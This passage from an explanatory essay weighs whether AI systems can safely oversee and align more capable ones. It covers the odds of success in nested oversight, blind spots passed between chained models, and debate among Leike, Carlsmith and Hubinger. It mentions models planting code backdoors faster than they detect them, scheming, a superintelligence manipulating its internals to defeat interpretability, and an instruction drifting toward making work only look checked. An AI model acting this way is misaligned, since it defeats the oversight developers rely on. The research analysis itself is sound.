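where n is the number of steps, Gⱼ is the overseer's skill at step j and Hⱼ is the skill of the system trying to defeat it.

For example, suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game, so that it beats an equally capable system 91% of the time, and that skill in both roles rises point for point with general capability. If the final system is 600 points more capable than the first overseer, a single check would succeed 24% of the time. Dividing that gap into two equal steps raises the overall chance of success to 41%, and three steps raise it to 44%, but six lower it to 37%. Extra steps eventually stop helping because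 an overseer sometimes loses even to an equally capable system.

When the game favours the system, one step is usually best. Engels and colleagues tested four games. In debate, Mafia and Wargames, more steps became useful as the gap grew. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for mid-sized gaps and one step for larger gaps, because as models became more capable, they improved faster at planting working backdoors than at detecting them.

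The formula multiplies the steps' chances of success, which assumes the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may not be. Three independent checks that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed 73% of the time. If each model passed on blind spots that lowered the second check's success rate to 80% and the third's to 70%, all three would succeed 50% of the time. Dependence can also help, since checks that always succeed or fail together would all succeed 90% of the time.

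Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* compares how models inherit blind spots to the telephone game. An instruction to check work carefully could gradually turn into one to make the work look carefully checked. A single check might miss such a small change, and the next model would start from the altered version.

The risk also builds up with each new generation. If every safety assessment has a 5% chance of approving a system that causes irreversible harm, the chance of getting through ten generations without such harm is about 60%. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of nuclear reactor operation.

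Experiments with chains of models have so far used tasks with known answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a series of Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on strategy games, with each student teaching the next. The largest model scored 38.1 when the smallest taught it directly, and only 39.1 at the end of an ordinary chain. A chain that filtered out the labels most likely to be wrong reached 48.2, and its final student did better than one trained on correct answers.

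The advantage grew along the chain, which is encouraging because errors could have built up instead. But filtering made much more difference than the chain alone, and this kind of filter learns from questions with known answers. Also, none of the models was trying to get its teacher or student to accept a false answer.

### When to rely on a system

Researchers who accept most of this evidence still disagree about how much is enough. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it well. That model can then work on aligning a superintelligence. Leike expects people to be able to read and understand the model's work, since it would be only about as capable as a human researcher.

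His optimism comes partly from automated audits like those Chen and colleagues ran with Petri. He calls these audits a very imperfect measure, but the best available. By this measure, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google became considerably more aligned during 2025, and fairly simple training almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour by Anthropic's agents. The break-ins that Anthropic discovered later in 2026 suggest that serious problems can exist even when audit scores are good.

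Leike also reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team's research on scalable oversight focused on them for much of 2025. He doesn't think this has to prevent automated research, because agents can work on problems with a measurable score, such as PGR, and make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments. Repeating experiments would rule out lucky results, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken assumption shared by every run.

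Carlsmith thinks "we have a real shot" at automating alignment research safely if people meet three conditions. They must be able to evaluate the research. They must either prevent scheming or get good work out of models despite it. They also need enough time, data, computing power and staff.

On the first condition, he distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still ask whether its authors are reputable and whether other physicists reviewed it. For an AI that does research, evidence about the process would come from studying how its behaviour generalises and from examining its internals.

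Carlsmith would start with research that experiments can test, because people have a good record of judging it. Automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on debate, generalisation and interpretability. The results would help people evaluate what he calls conceptual research, which no experiment can settle in time, so people can only think and argue about it. He considers safety assessments at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine the experimental results into an estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that the first automated researchers won't require major conceptual advances.

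Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) takes the more modest position that developers can catch and fix misalignment even if they can't solve alignment. The title refers to the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers wouldn't need to get everything right the first time, provided that they detect the problem while they can still correct it.

Bowkis and colleagues don't think developers can count on catching a mistaken safety assessment in time. They want agents that perform reliably on hard-to-supervise tasks the first time, so they call for a predictive account of generalisation or better ways to evaluate the real task.

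Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) also calls for a science of generalisation, and argues that success with present models is little evidence about superhuman ones. He considers most current models "pretty well aligned", but argues that people can still read what these models do and decide whether it is acceptable, which gives them ground truth to improve from. The misaligned behaviour researchers had found was also easy to detect, because it was often explicit in the models' reasoning.

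Hubinger thinks developers will have to "one-shot" alignment for systems beyond human judgement, choosing a training process they trust without being able to check the result reliably. He expects the strongest evidence for such a process to come from trying it first on models with deliberately created flaws. He also supports automating alignment research, but thinks people must keep working on the hard parts themselves, because otherwise they wouldn't know what to ask the automated researcher to do or how to judge its work.

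### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement depends on whether people can recognise good alignment research when an AI system of roughly human ability produces it. Leike expects they can, because it is their own field. Carlsmith is less sure, since experts already disagree about which human research is good. Experts can also usually assume that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but they may not be able to assume the same of an AI.

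One reader of Leike's post adds that judgement isn't a separate part of research that people can check on its own. An agent writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, and related models could all make the same mistakes in them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a direct test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. A low detection rate would count strongly against Leike's expectation.

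Order also matters, because Leike's plan works best if a trustworthy automated researcher arrives before the hard problems do. Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, because it rewards gaining resources and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would cause a catastrophic problem at 20–25%, and in November 2025 he thought developers had barely begun such training. By contrast, he had lowered his estimate for misalignment caused by pretraining alone from 5–10% to 1–5%, after models had grown substantially without showing it.

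If a good automated researcher needs long real-world training, developers will face Hubinger's problem before they have the researcher that was supposed to solve it. Carlsmith suggests this training may not be necessary, because each system could work on a limited task with a short-term target even though alignment research has a long-term goal. Developers could learn something about this by comparing models trained on long projects with equally capable ones trained on short tasks, but only while they can still detect the difference.

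They also disagree about how far evidence from safe situations applies to unsafe ones. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world if it had the chance. Carlsmith replies that people often make sound predictions about untested situations. For example, before handing Bob a butcher's knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him with it. But people have long experience of other people with knives, and none of superhuman AI. The comparison is stronger for an automated researcher of human ability, and Carlsmith thinks the objection is weaker in that case.

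Evidence from inside models could reduce the difference. Hubinger argues that a more capable model may get better at behaving well in a test, but won't clearly get better at doing so without thinking about the test. If that is right, interpretability could remain useful after people can no longer judge a model's behaviour. But Carlsmith raises the possibility that a superintelligence could manipulate its own internal states to defeat interpretability tools. Researchers can test existing models for this, but they would have to extrapolate a negative result to more capable ones.

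Finally, nobody knows how much time there will be between one generation and the next. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that AI companies fear people will be "left in the dust" unless AI takes over safety work. Leike expects a fairly continuous transition, but he says that AI has begun to improve itself and that progress may become much faster. Small steps are useful only if developers can stop at each one long enough to gather evidence. If the next system is much more capable by the time they finish assessing the last, they will again have to extrapolate across a large gap.
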